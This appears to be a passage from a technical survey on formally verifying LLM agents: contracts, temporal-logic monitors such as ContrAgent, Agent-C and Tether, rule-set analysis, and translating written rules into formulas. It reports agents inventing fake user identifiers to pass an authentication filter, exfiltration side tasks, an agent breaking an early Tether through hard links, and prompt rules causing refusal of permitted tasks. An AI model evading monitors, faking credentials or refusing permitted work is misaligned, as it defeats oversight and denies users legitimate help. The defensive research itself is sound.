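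Even this guard can fail if the harness runs two tool calls at once. Both calls might read a total of $0, pass the test and pay $75 each. The proof assumed that nothing happens between the test and the payment, so the harness has to carry out the test and payment as a single indivisible step. The same problem arises over longer periods. A manager might approve a refund for a damaged item and withdraw the approval an hour later, while the agent's trusted state still contains it.

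Computer scientists have extended Hoare logic to handle such interference. In *rely-guarantee* reasoning, each parallel part of a program has a contract that also lists which changes by other parts it tolerates and which changes it may make itself. With *separation logic*, a proof about one part can leave out any data that part does not touch. Koomullil sketches how both could apply to tool calls but has not yet implemented them in the Lean-checked gate.

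Some requirements cannot be expressed as contracts on single tools. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email one customer's record to another customer. Each call can satisfy its contract while the combination leaks data, so LLMbda tracks the labels of values from one call to the next.

Writing enough contracts for a large system also takes a lot of work. Ding and colleagues have a language model write them, based mainly on how the rest of the program uses each function, because a contract based on the function's own code can repeat that code's bugs. In one case, a function in a C compiler failed to recognise the keyword `nullptr`. The contract that a model derived from the function's code repeated the mistake, but the one derived from its callers did not.

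Ding and colleagues' tool found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines. However, a language model also does the tool's reasoning, so finding no bugs doesn't prove that a system has none. A failed Hoare proof doesn't establish a bug either, because the invariant may be too weak. Ding and colleagues therefore report a suspected bug only after a test has triggered it. Incorrectness logic, a separate system, supports proofs that a bug is real.

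Rules about order and time are also awkward to express as contracts. The rule "Verify the customer's identity before every refund, and again after a change of address" needs a variable that records whether a verification is still current, and every tool that can change an address has to reset it. A programmer can add these variables by hand, but each new such rule may affect the contracts of many tools.

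## Temporal rules over whole runs and the monitors that check them

*Temporal logic* has operators for "earlier", "later" and "always", so one formula can express a rule about order and time. A program can turn the formula into a *monitor*, which reads a trace event by event and maintains the variables that a programmer would otherwise add to the contracts by hand.

### Faults that no single action shows

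*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory. A check that looks at one command at a time has to allow both or block both.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tests its monitor, ContrAgent, on four constructed traces of this kind. In one, the agent pays a refund before the required check instead of after it. In another, it makes a third transfer although the rules allow only two. ContrAgent caught all four faults. A check without memory misses them because every call in these traces also occurs in some compliant trace.

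### Formulas over finite traces

Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) for reasoning about programs in 1977. LTL describes infinite runs, but most agent runs end, so agent monitors tend to use a version for finite traces, LTLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described in 2013. A formula is true or false at each event of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first event. These are the main operators:

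```
X p      p holds at the next event (false if there is none)
F p      p holds now or at some later event
G p      p holds now and at every later event
p U q    q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that
O p      p holds now or held at some earlier event ("once")
```

With them, the approval rule for a shop with many orders looks like this:

```
for every order o and every amount a:
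    G ( refund(o, a) and a > 100  implies  O approved(o) )
```

At every point of the run, if the agent refunds more than $100 on order o, a manager has approved o at some earlier point.

The operator O refers to the past. Future operators alone can express the same rule: either the agent never makes a large refund on o, or it makes none until a manager approves o. Past operators don't let LTL express anything new about a complete run, but they often make a formula shorter and closer to the rule's wording.

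The phrase "for every order o" is a *quantifier over data*, which plain LTL lacks. Xiao and colleagues' formula for "refund only after a check" has no quantifier, so a single check permits every later refund. If a shop wrote its approval rule that way, an agent could get order 17 approved and then refund order 18, unless a developer added a test that compares the order numbers. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) handles quantifiers by collecting the values that occur in a trace, such as all the order numbers, and checking one copy of the formula for each.

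*Metric* temporal logics add time limits to the operators. If approvals lapse after 24 hours, the rule needs "once within the last 24 hours" in place of O, and the monitor has to store the time of each order's latest approval. A deadline such as "answer every complaint within 24 hours" also requires a timer, because a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would not detect the deadline passing. ContrAgent can test how long ago an event happened, but its formal model leaves out time.

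### Building the monitor

For a single order, the monitor of the approval rule needs three states.

| State of order o | Manager approves o | Refund on o, up to $100 | Refund on o, above $100 | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Unlocked | Locked | Violated | Locked |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

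Every order starts locked. Such a table is a *finite automaton*, and every LTLf formula without data quantifiers has an equivalent one. The full monitor runs one copy of the automaton per order, but until a violation occurs it needs to store only a list of approved orders, since all the others are still locked.

The next table follows two runs that share their first three events.

| Event | Order 17 | Order 18 | Verdict |
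|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests approval of order 17 | Locked | Locked | Undecided |
| The manager approves order 17 | Unlocked | Locked | Undecided |
| The agent refunds $150 on order 17 | Unlocked | Locked | Undecided |
| *Compliant run:* the agent refunds $60 on order 18 and the run ends | Unlocked | Locked | Satisfied |
| *Violating run:* the agent refunds $150 on order 18 | Unlocked | Violated | Violated |

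The manager's approval settles whether the rule holds for order 17, because no later event can lock that order again. The rule as a whole stays undecided until the run ends, because the agent may always turn to another order.

Automata can become very large for complicated formulas, so ContrAgent doesn't build them in full. It keeps a *residual formula*, which describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and rewrites it after each event. For the rule "A confirmation must eventually follow every refund", the residual starts as the rule itself. After a refund it becomes "A confirmation must still come, and the rule continues to hold", and after the confirmation it becomes the original rule again. The amount of computation per rewrite doesn't depend on the length of the run.

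ContrAgent never reports a permanent violation wrongly, but it can report one late. For example, if one rule requires a refund and another forbids all refunds, the rewriting may keep both rules without detecting that no future events can satisfy them together.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

The verdict "undecided" covers two different situations, so Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts.

| Verdict so far | Example |
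|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | "The agent checks the customer's identity at least once", after the check |
| Satisfied for now | The approval rule, while no breach has occurred |
| Violated for now | "A confirmation must eventually follow every refund", after a refund and before its confirmation |
| Permanently violated | The approval rule, after an unapproved refund of $150 |

The confirmation rule is a liveness property, so no unfinished run can violate it. In LTLf, the rule is either satisfied or violated once the run ends, and ContrAgent then counts every unfulfilled duty as a failure. An agent that runs indefinitely has no such end, so its rules need deadlines.

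A monitor that works by blocking calls can enforce only rules that forbid something. It can stop a refund, but it can't make the agent send a confirmation. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of its unfulfilled duties when a session is about to end.

An LTL formula is true or false of one trace, so it can't express a rate. A probabilistic temporal logic such as PCTL can express the claim that a breach occurs with probability at most 0.001. For the refund table the probability is 2/13, so the claim is false.

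Expressing a hyperproperty requires a logic that quantifies over traces, such as HyperLTL. A HyperLTL formula could require the agent to take the same actions in any two runs whose orders differ only in the customer's name. For a random policy, the formula has to compare probabilities instead, and a monitor cannot observe those from a single run.

### Stopping a forbidden call

Recent systems differ in how people write the rules and when the check happens. Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) intervenes earliest.

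| System | Rules | Point of intervention | Benchmark | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Predicates such as Before and After, with data from calls and tools | While the model generates a call | τ-bench | 100% conformance |
| ContrAgent | Contracts in LTLf | Before a call runs, or on a finished trace | SOPBench | 98% of forbidden tasks blocked, 90% of permitted tasks completed |
| AgentLTL | LTL with quantifiers over data | Before a call runs, on a finished trace, or in training | Synthetic workflows | Better compliance for five of seven models |
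| Tether | Labels on files, with rules that test them | After a trial run in a sandbox | MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena | All 344 attacks within its scope blocked, 4.7% false alarms |

In Agent-C's language, the approval rule is a single predicate:

```
Before( refund(order = o1, amount = a),  a > 100,
        f: ask_manager(order = o2),      o1 == o2 && output(f) == "granted" )
```

Agent-C translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into first-order logic. It then runs Z3, a *solver* that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetical conditions. Agent-C permits the call only if Z3 finds that some continuation of the run would satisfy all the rules. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and keep the model's work up to that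 point. Commercial services don't provide the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to repeat the whole query.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100%. This is what Agent-C's soundness theorem predicts, but the theorem has several conditions:

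- **The formulas express the intended rules.** Kamath and colleagues translated the benchmark's written rules into Agent-C's language themselves.
- **The lookup functions are correct.** A rule may depend on facts outside the trace, such as an order's original payment method, and the tools' developers have to supply functions that read them.
- **Nothing else changes the tools' data during a run.** A second agent or a customer using the shop's website would break this condition.
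- **The run ends properly.** Suppose a rule requires an email after each refund. Agent-C will allow the refund because a compliant continuation exists on paper. If the email service then fails, the run ends in an error state, which the whole-run theorem does not cover.

Success rates also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, which favours a guarded agent. In a more independent test, they listed the harmful actions by hand for 34 adversarial tasks. Agent-C allowed none of these actions, while some alternatives caused harm in more than 20% of cases.

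ContrAgent's contracts cover whole traces, unlike contracts on single tools. Each consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that an authorisation service supplies valid data, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, an operator can see whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the model a message that names the missing step.

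Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, which has explicit procedures for seven areas of customer service. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks from each area. With no rules, the model completed 91% of the permitted tasks but refrained from only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the rules in the prompt, it refrained from 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones because it refused too much. When a second model judged every call, only 24% of permitted tasks succeeded. ContrAgent avoided this trade-off. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while putting the rules in the prompt prevented only 45%.

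SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured conditions, which are much easier to turn into formulas than an ordinary staff handbook. The 98% may also not carry over to other runs. Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded traces from 23 models and caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the misses to rules the contracts did not cover rather than to misread events.

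Elkoussy and Perez compared two forms of enforcement on seven models. In the milder form, AgentLTL blocks a violating call with a warning but lets it through if the model repeats it. This improved compliance for five models, and Gemma-4-31B's average score rose from 0.789 to 0.961. The stricter form ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four models because they could no longer recover from their mistakes. But only the stricter form could support a guarantee, since under the milder one an agent can break any rule by repeating the call.

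### Scoring and training with the same rules

The AgentLTL scores measure how much of a procedure an agent followed. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the combined weight of the satisfied rules divided by the combined weight of all the rules. An agent that satisfies rules with weights 3 and 2 but breaks one with weight 5 scores 0.5. The score doesn't show which rule the agent broke, so a shop that allows no unapproved refunds has to check the verdict on its refund rule separately.

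The scores show that correct answers often occur without correct procedure, and vice versa. In runs without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94% of the time but scored only 0.735 on compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 on compliance but answered correctly only 43% of the time.

Compliance figures also depend heavily on which rules count. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded traces from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Depending on the area, Claude 3.7 reliably solved 25% to 60% of the tasks over four attempts, but it reliably solved none without breaking a rule. In nearly all of its successful traces, it broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it reliably solved 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three areas without breaking any of the others.

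Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, the model's compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2%. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace, so the temporal rules may not explain the whole gain. The tools in these tasks perform simple arithmetic, and Elkoussy and Perez have not yet repeated the experiment with other models.

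Training changes the policy, whereas a monitor filters the policy's calls without changing it. A trained agent may attempt fewer violations, but the score does not put an upper bound on how often it will still attempt one.

An agent can also satisfy a rule that begins with "for every" by doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must have appeared in some tool's output. More answers satisfied the rule under a stricter prompt, but for the larger models, most of the additional passing answers were refusals, which contain nothing to check.

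### Rules about data in a command shell

Agent-C, ContrAgent and AgentLTL all read tool calls with known names and arguments. But an agent with a command shell can run a Python script that reads a file and uploads it, and the command itself may not reveal this. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the program's *system calls* (its requests to the operating system) and infers abstract actions from them, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules allow these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

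Tether's memory consists of labels rather than temporal formulas. Every file has a label, and copying a file passes its label on. In the inventory example, the copy operation changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". A rule that permits uploads only of public files then blocks the second upload. Labels track data through any number of intermediate copies. According to Sistla and colleagues, monitors that search a history of events can trace data back only through a fixed number of steps.

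ContrAgent uses a simpler method to recognise untrusted data. For example, it blocks a call if the recipient's address came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned the address, and the task doesn't require it. On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, this lowered the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But ContrAgent compares values directly, so it cannot follow information the model has reworded.

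Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration, in which some agents also pursue a harmful side task. They compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode stopped 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When also given Tether's rules, Auto Mode stopped 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, raising fewer false alarms than Tether but missing more attacks.

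Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it can observe and interpret every action. This excludes runs that use background processes or databases, although stricter rules can block those. Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as impossible for any monitor of this kind to judge, because judging them requires understanding content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

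The rates may also be somewhat optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues refined their rules on runs from the same benchmarks. Some false alarms are hard to avoid with this method. For example, if an agent searches all files for a word, the search program opens the secret ones too, and Tether has to treat them as files the agent has read.

### What Tether's proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's rule engine in Lean and used Lean to prove several properties that hold for any rule set in Tether's language. If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules cannot overturn the denial. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

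They also proved seven invariants for the 24 rules of their test, including that secret data can reach only local hosts and that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot then gain administrator rights. The proofs cover arbitrarily long sequences of abstract actions, using the same kind of induction as the proof for the refund guard. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checked every step, so a mistake by the model could not have produced a false theorem.

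The step from system calls to abstract actions has no such proof. If Tether misses a copy, the report keeps its "public" label, and the engine correctly applies the rules to a false record. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy.

Sistla and colleagues tested the inference step instead. They generated random sequences of file operations, carried them out through many mechanisms, and compared the inferred actions with the intended ones. They also had an agent attack Tether. Against an early version, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, through gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Two revisions later, none succeeded. This is good evidence that Tether stops the attacks they tried, but unlike the proofs, it doesn't rule out others.

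### Analysing the rule set before deployment

A solver can also check a rule set for conflicts before any agent runs. ContrAgent tests whether some run could satisfy all the contracts and, if not, lists the smallest groups that conflict. For example, a limit of five calls to a tool conflicts with a requirement of more than seven.

This test can overlook conflicts that arise only in certain situations. Suppose one rule requires a refund after every complaint about a damaged item, and another forbids refunds once the customer's bank has reversed the payment. If the bank reverses the payment and the customer then complains, the agent can't finish the run without breaking a rule. But a run without complaints can satisfy both rules, so the test finds no conflict. To find it, an analyst has to check whether any run with a reversal followed by a complaint can satisfy both rules.

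A rule set can also permit too much. *Containment* analysis compares two versions by searching for an action that the new one allows and the old one denies. If a shop accidentally raises its limit for unapproved refunds from $100 to $150, the solver might return an unapproved refund of $120 as a counterexample. If no such action exists, the new version is no more permissive than the old one.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses Z3 for a containment check of this kind. Sistla and colleagues point out that this check analyses single actions, as does the analysis for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Such a check could confirm that no single call pays more than $100 without approval, but it would miss the earlier case of two $75 payments on one order. To catch that case, the analysis has to cover sequences of actions, as Tether's invariants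 do.

AWS Greenlight, a service in preview, analyses rules for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from documents that a team selects. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and logged calls the change would block. Greenlight denies access by default, so a missing rule is more likely to block legitimate work than to allow access that should be denied. The article describes planned uses, including one at Delta Air Lines, but reports no error rates.

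Greenlight can enforce the approved rules in two places outside the agent's harness, where the agent can't change them. One is AgentCore Gateway, which checks every request before it reaches a tool (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Teams can write the gateway's rules in English, which the service converts to Cedar (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). The other is Strands Box, an agent sandbox. Its rule language, Dogwood, extends Cedar with temporal logic over past tool calls, so it can express rules about the order of calls.

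These analyses prove facts about the rules alone, so, as with the guard proof, their results hold for every model behind the gateway, provided that the gateway enforces the rules and every payment passes through it. A shop can therefore replace the model without repeating the analysis, but the analysis does not show how the new model will behave within the rules.

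## From written rules to formulas

A monitor checks a formula, but a shop's rules usually start as English sentences in a staff handbook, so they have to be translated. In Greenlight, a language model writes the first draft of the translation. For Agent-C's tests, the researchers translated the rules themselves. The later proofs start from the formula, so they can't reveal a mistake in the translation.

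A formula can go wrong in three ways. It may mean something other than its author intended, it may be vacuously true, or its basic terms may have no reliable detector.

### One sentence, several formulas

Suppose a handbook contains the rule "Refund only with a manager's approval." An employee can ask a colleague how it applies in an unusual case, but someone writing the rule as a formula has to settle such cases in advance.

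| Question | Strict answer | Loose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which order does an approval cover? | The one it names | Any order by that customer |
| Up to what amount? | The amount the manager saw | Any amount |
| How long does it last? | 24 hours | For ever |
| Who counts as a manager? | A named list of people | Anyone logged in as a manager |
| Can a manager withdraw it? | Yes, until the refund | No |
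| How many refunds does it cover? | One | Any number |

Six questions with two answers each give 2^6 = 64 different rules, and the sentence in the handbook is compatible with all of them.

Even after someone has answered these questions, two formulas can both look right and still disagree. Here are two candidates for a single order o:

```
A:  G ( refund(o)  implies  O approved(o) )
B:  ( not refund(o) )  U  approved(o)
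```

Formula A is the earlier approval formula without its $100 limit. Formula B is easy to mistake for the same rule because it resembles "no refund until approval", but its operator U also requires the approval to come eventually, which the English word "until" does not. Suppose the manager refuses, the agent tells the customer, and the run ends. This run satisfies A because it contains no refund, but it violates B because the approval never came. A monitor for B would therefore report a breach by an agent that did everything right. If the monitor also reminded the agent of unfulfilled duties, the agent might keep asking a manager who had already said no.

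Formula A does not account for withdrawals. The operator S ("since") can close this gap. The formula p S q means that q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every event after that.

```
C:  G ( refund(o)  implies  ( not withdrawn(o) ) S approved(o) )
```

The next table compares the three formulas on four short runs.

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, refund | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
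| Refusal, no refund | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Approval, withdrawal, refund | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Approval, refund, second refund | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

All three formulas accept the last run, in which the agent issues two refunds on one approval. If the shop wants each approval to cover only one refund, the formula must also require that no earlier refund has used that approval.

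### True for an empty reason

A statement of the form "if the agent refunds, then a manager has approved" is true of every run without a refund. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. It is harmless in a single run, since many runs involve no refund. But suppose `refund(o)` stands for calls to a tool named `refund`, and an engineer renames the tool `issue_refund`. No event matches the condition any more, so the monitor reports that every run complies, including those with unapproved refunds.

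An auditor can expose the problem by replacing the part of formula A after "implies" with "false", which turns A into "the agent never refunds the order". If a month of logs satisfies this new formula for every order, nothing in those logs tested the original rule. A shop that paid 400 refunds that month then knows that its monitor isn't detecting them.

Contracts can be vacuous too. A contract like ContrAgent's holds whenever its assumption about the environment is false. If the assumption mentions a data field that the authorisation service no longer sends, the contract may hold whatever the agent does. An impossible precondition also makes any Hoare triple true, but a harness that checks the precondition will block every call, so somebody will notice.

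### Terms that nothing can detect

Each basic term in a formula needs a detector, a program that determines from the recorded events whether the term is true. For `approved(o)` this is easy if managers approve orders by pressing a button that stores the order number. If they answer in a chat, the detector has to determine whether "Fine, but check with Sam first" is an approval.

A detector may also accept a fake identifier. Dantas and colleagues report that when the filter blocked the direct route, the agents in the customer-transaction study invented user identifiers to get past the authentication step. The filter recognised the fakes, but a detector that only checked whether an identifier was present would have treated the customer as identified. Dantas and colleagues compare the coverage of seven systems, and none of them fully checks whether an agent's identifiers are genuine.

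"Harmful" is much harder to formalize than "approved". Approvals exist only through a shop's own procedures, so the shop can decide what counts as one, but it can't decide what counts as harm. Whether an email harms someone depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. Most of this happens after the run and leaves no event in the trace. People also disagree about whose losses matter more when a refund would help a customer at the shop's expense. Harm also comes in degrees, while a term in a formula is either true or false, so someone has to choose a threshold.

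One option is to replace "harmful" with something observable, such as "contains a card number". Software can detect this reliably, but the formula no longer means the same thing as the handbook's rule, because a message can do harm without containing a card number.

Another option is to have a second model judge each message. The judge can take context into account, but the monitor's guarantee then covers only the judge's answers. If the judge misses a harmful message, the run still satisfies the formula. Small error rates also add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it will flag at least one in about 18% of runs with 20 harmless messages (1 − 0.99^20). A vendor's update to the judge can change the verdict on an old trace, and an attacker can write text to manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

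Dantas and colleagues report one study in which model judges reviewed plans and found up to 90% of the faults (recall), with up to 100% of their objections correct (precision). They rate that study at high risk of bias. They warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan may justify it when asked to review it.

### How well models write postconditions

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested whether 24 language models could turn a program's English description into preconditions and postconditions. They adapted 40 tasks from a public programming benchmark, changing each one so that memorised answers would not help. For the postcondition, each model received the description and a few examples. It had to state the postcondition in English, then write it as a Python function that accepts or rejects an output. Every model attempted every task ten times.

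The study required *full* postconditions, which accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the full postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. Without the first half, the condition is too weak, because it accepts 20 as the largest of 5, 2 and 10. If it also required the result not to be negative, it would be too strong, because it would reject −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10. Perhaps nobody will notice a refund rule that is too weak, although customers will complain about one that is too strong.

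The best model, Claude 3.7, was right in 78% of attempts on average, while the best open models reached 47%. No model solved every task. Of Claude 3.7's postconditions that passed the hand-written tests, 32 (9.6%) failed automatically generated tests, even though the hand-written tests exercised every branch of the programs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

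A better model can't remove an ambiguity in an English description. One description required the program to replace "spaces" with a dash. Some of Claude 3.7's answers treated a vertical tab, a rarely used layout character, as a space, but the reference solution did not. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was arguably ambiguous.

### How well models write temporal formulas

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide translation into three steps. The translator first replaces phrases that name events or conditions with placeholders, so the handbook rule becomes "prop1 only with prop2". It then translates the resulting sentence into logic. Finally, it links each placeholder to a term defined in the system, such as `approved(o)`. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, covers three settings and separates errors in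 logic from errors in linking. In one warehouse sentence, for example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to be linked to `search(wine_glass)`.

NL2TL, which uses a model trained for this kind of translation, was the best of the three existing systems tested. It made no logical errors when given correct placeholders, but roughly half of its complete formulas were wrong.

| Share of correct formulas | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
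|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NL2TL, all steps | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| GinSign, all steps | 93.4% | 98.3% | 95.0% |

Most of the loss came from linking. In the warehouse setting, the best general-purpose model tested linked only 34.4% of the terms correctly.

The last row comes from *GinSign*, a follow-up by the same group (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025). It gives the translator a complete list of the system's terms and their types. A small language model first picks the action, such as `refund`, then picks each argument from the items of the right type, which for `refund` are the orders. The result is always a term that exists in the system, though it may be the wrong one.

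GinSign does less well with unfamiliar vocabulary. When English and colleagues trained it on two settings and tested it on the third, its F1 score, which combines missed and wrong links, fell from 100% in the main test to 51–87% for actions, and from 91–98% to 61–68% for arguments. GinSign also can't handle quantifiers or time limits, both of which the full approval rule needs.

The benchmark is also easier than a handbook because a program generated its sentences from 43 templates, each with one correct formula. The scores therefore measure how well a system translates unambiguous sentences, but not whether it recognises that a rule such as "Refund only with a manager's approval" has many possible meanings.

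Dantas and colleagues report a wider gap between correct syntax and correct meaning in their survey. In several studies, models wrote temporal formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. On Planetarium, a benchmark for a language that describes planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs had correct syntax, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A verifier that works from a wrong description can approve an unsafe plan, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

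These figures are weak evidence about current agents. The Planetarium result comes from one benchmark and an older model, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating, Very Low. They give the same rating to seven of their nine principal claims. Only eight of their 38 studies deal mainly with writing specifications, which they consider the bottleneck. In a later check of the selection, the original reviewer and two colleagues all judged that three of the translation papers didn't meet the survey's own criteria because they did not involve agents. The check also found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

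### Rules left in English

A shop could put its written rules in the prompt, or train the model on them, instead of translating them into formulas. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on principles written in plain English. Dantas and colleagues object that two such principles may conflict and that nobody can prove or disprove that the model complies with any of them.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether models follow the definitions they receive or fall back on familiar ones. Using PLSemanticsBench, they gave eleven models a program in a small version of C and transition rules like those of the refund agent, and asked for the final values of all variables. In one variant, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<"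 meant "greater than". In another, letters from an ancient alphabet replaced the familiar symbols and keywords. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models could read the notation almost perfectly.

The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models on short programs adapted from human-written code.

| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
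|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The high scores in the second column are weak evidence that the models followed the rules, because they did nearly as well without any. Swapped meanings lowered accuracy far more than unfamiliar symbols did for every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy barely dropped with either. On long machine-generated programs, though, even Gemini's accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 39% with swapped ones. When the models had to list every rule application and intermediate state, only four got any short program completely right, and the best score was 35%.

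These results suggest a risk for prompts that redefine ordinary words. Suppose a shop's prompt states that "manager" excludes assistant managers and that "refund" includes store credit. A model might apply these definitions at first but later revert to the everyday meanings, especially in a long run. A newly coined term, such as "level-2 approver", may be safer because it has no everyday meaning to revert to. This is an inference from a test on program symbols, not shop rules, and newer models may be more reliable. A guard in code avoids the problem because it applies the same definition every time, but a model that drafts formulas is still at risk because it also has to apply the shop's definitions.

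### Checking a translation

**Example traces.** A handbook's author may not be able to read the candidate formulas but can judge a short story: "A manager approves a refund, withdraws the approval, and the agent pays. Is that allowed?" A solver can find such stories by searching for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula and violates another. Each clear answer rules out at least one of the two formulas.

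VLTL-Bench provides some evidence for this method because it includes one compliant and one violating trace for each rule. In the search-and-rescue setting, 75.0% of NL2TL's formulas accepted the compliant trace and 79.4% rejected the violating one. Only 54.4% did both, which is also the share of formulas that were correct. In the other settings, the share that did both was also equal or nearly equal to the share that were correct. A shop therefore needs both kinds of example, since a formula that checks nothing accepts every compliant trace.

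However, the benchmark's traces came from people who knew the right formula. Searching among the shop's own candidates can't expose an error that they all share. Formulas A, B and C all accept a second refund on one approval, so comparing them wouldn't prompt the shop to ask whether that should be allowed.

**Translation back into English.** Another check is to have a person or a model describe the formula in English, without seeing the original sentence, and show the author the result. The author may notice a wrong term or an added condition, but is much less likely to notice an omission, because they may overlook the same case again. The translation can also hide an error in the logic. The natural description of formula B is "The agent does not refund the order until a manager approves it", which sounds correct but omits the requirement that a manager eventually approve the order.

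A team can have several models translate the same sentence into a formula and use a solver to test whether the formulas are equivalent. Disagreement suggests that the sentence is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. In one of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, a program had to find the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 both wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but wrongly counted repeated digits as well as letters. None of the 24 models solved this task in ten attempts.

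**Contradictions.** The solver's check for conflicts within a rule set can also expose a bad translation. For example, if another rule forbids managers from approving orders from suspended accounts, formula B conflicts with it for every such order, because B requires an approval. But a formula can be wrong without contradicting any other rule, as formula A would be if it referred to a tool that no longer exists.

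Some translation tools ask the author about unclear points, and others break a long requirement into simpler parts. According to Dantas and colleagues, both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them. No study they reviewed reports a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. A question about withdrawn approvals helps only if the tool asks it and the shop has decided on an answer.

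All these checks assume the detectors are correct. To find out whether "approved" is true when it should be, the shop has to sample real chats, have people mark the approvals by hand, and compare their marks with the detector's output. For "harmful", people may disagree about the right marks, which limits how accurately anyone can measure the detector.

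## Proofs about the trained network itself

A guard proof doesn't use any facts about the model, so it can't show that an agent asks for approval when it should, or that the guard rarely has to block anything. These are properties of the policy, and to prove them we have to treat the trained network as one particular function.

Proofs about a trained network are possible in principle because its weights and arithmetic form an exact program. A typical claim is that if the input lies in one region, the output lies in another, which resembles a Hoare triple. These proofs are difficult because the network performs so many operations. For a language model, it is also difficult to state a useful claim at all.

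### Bounds for a tiny network

Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and the output

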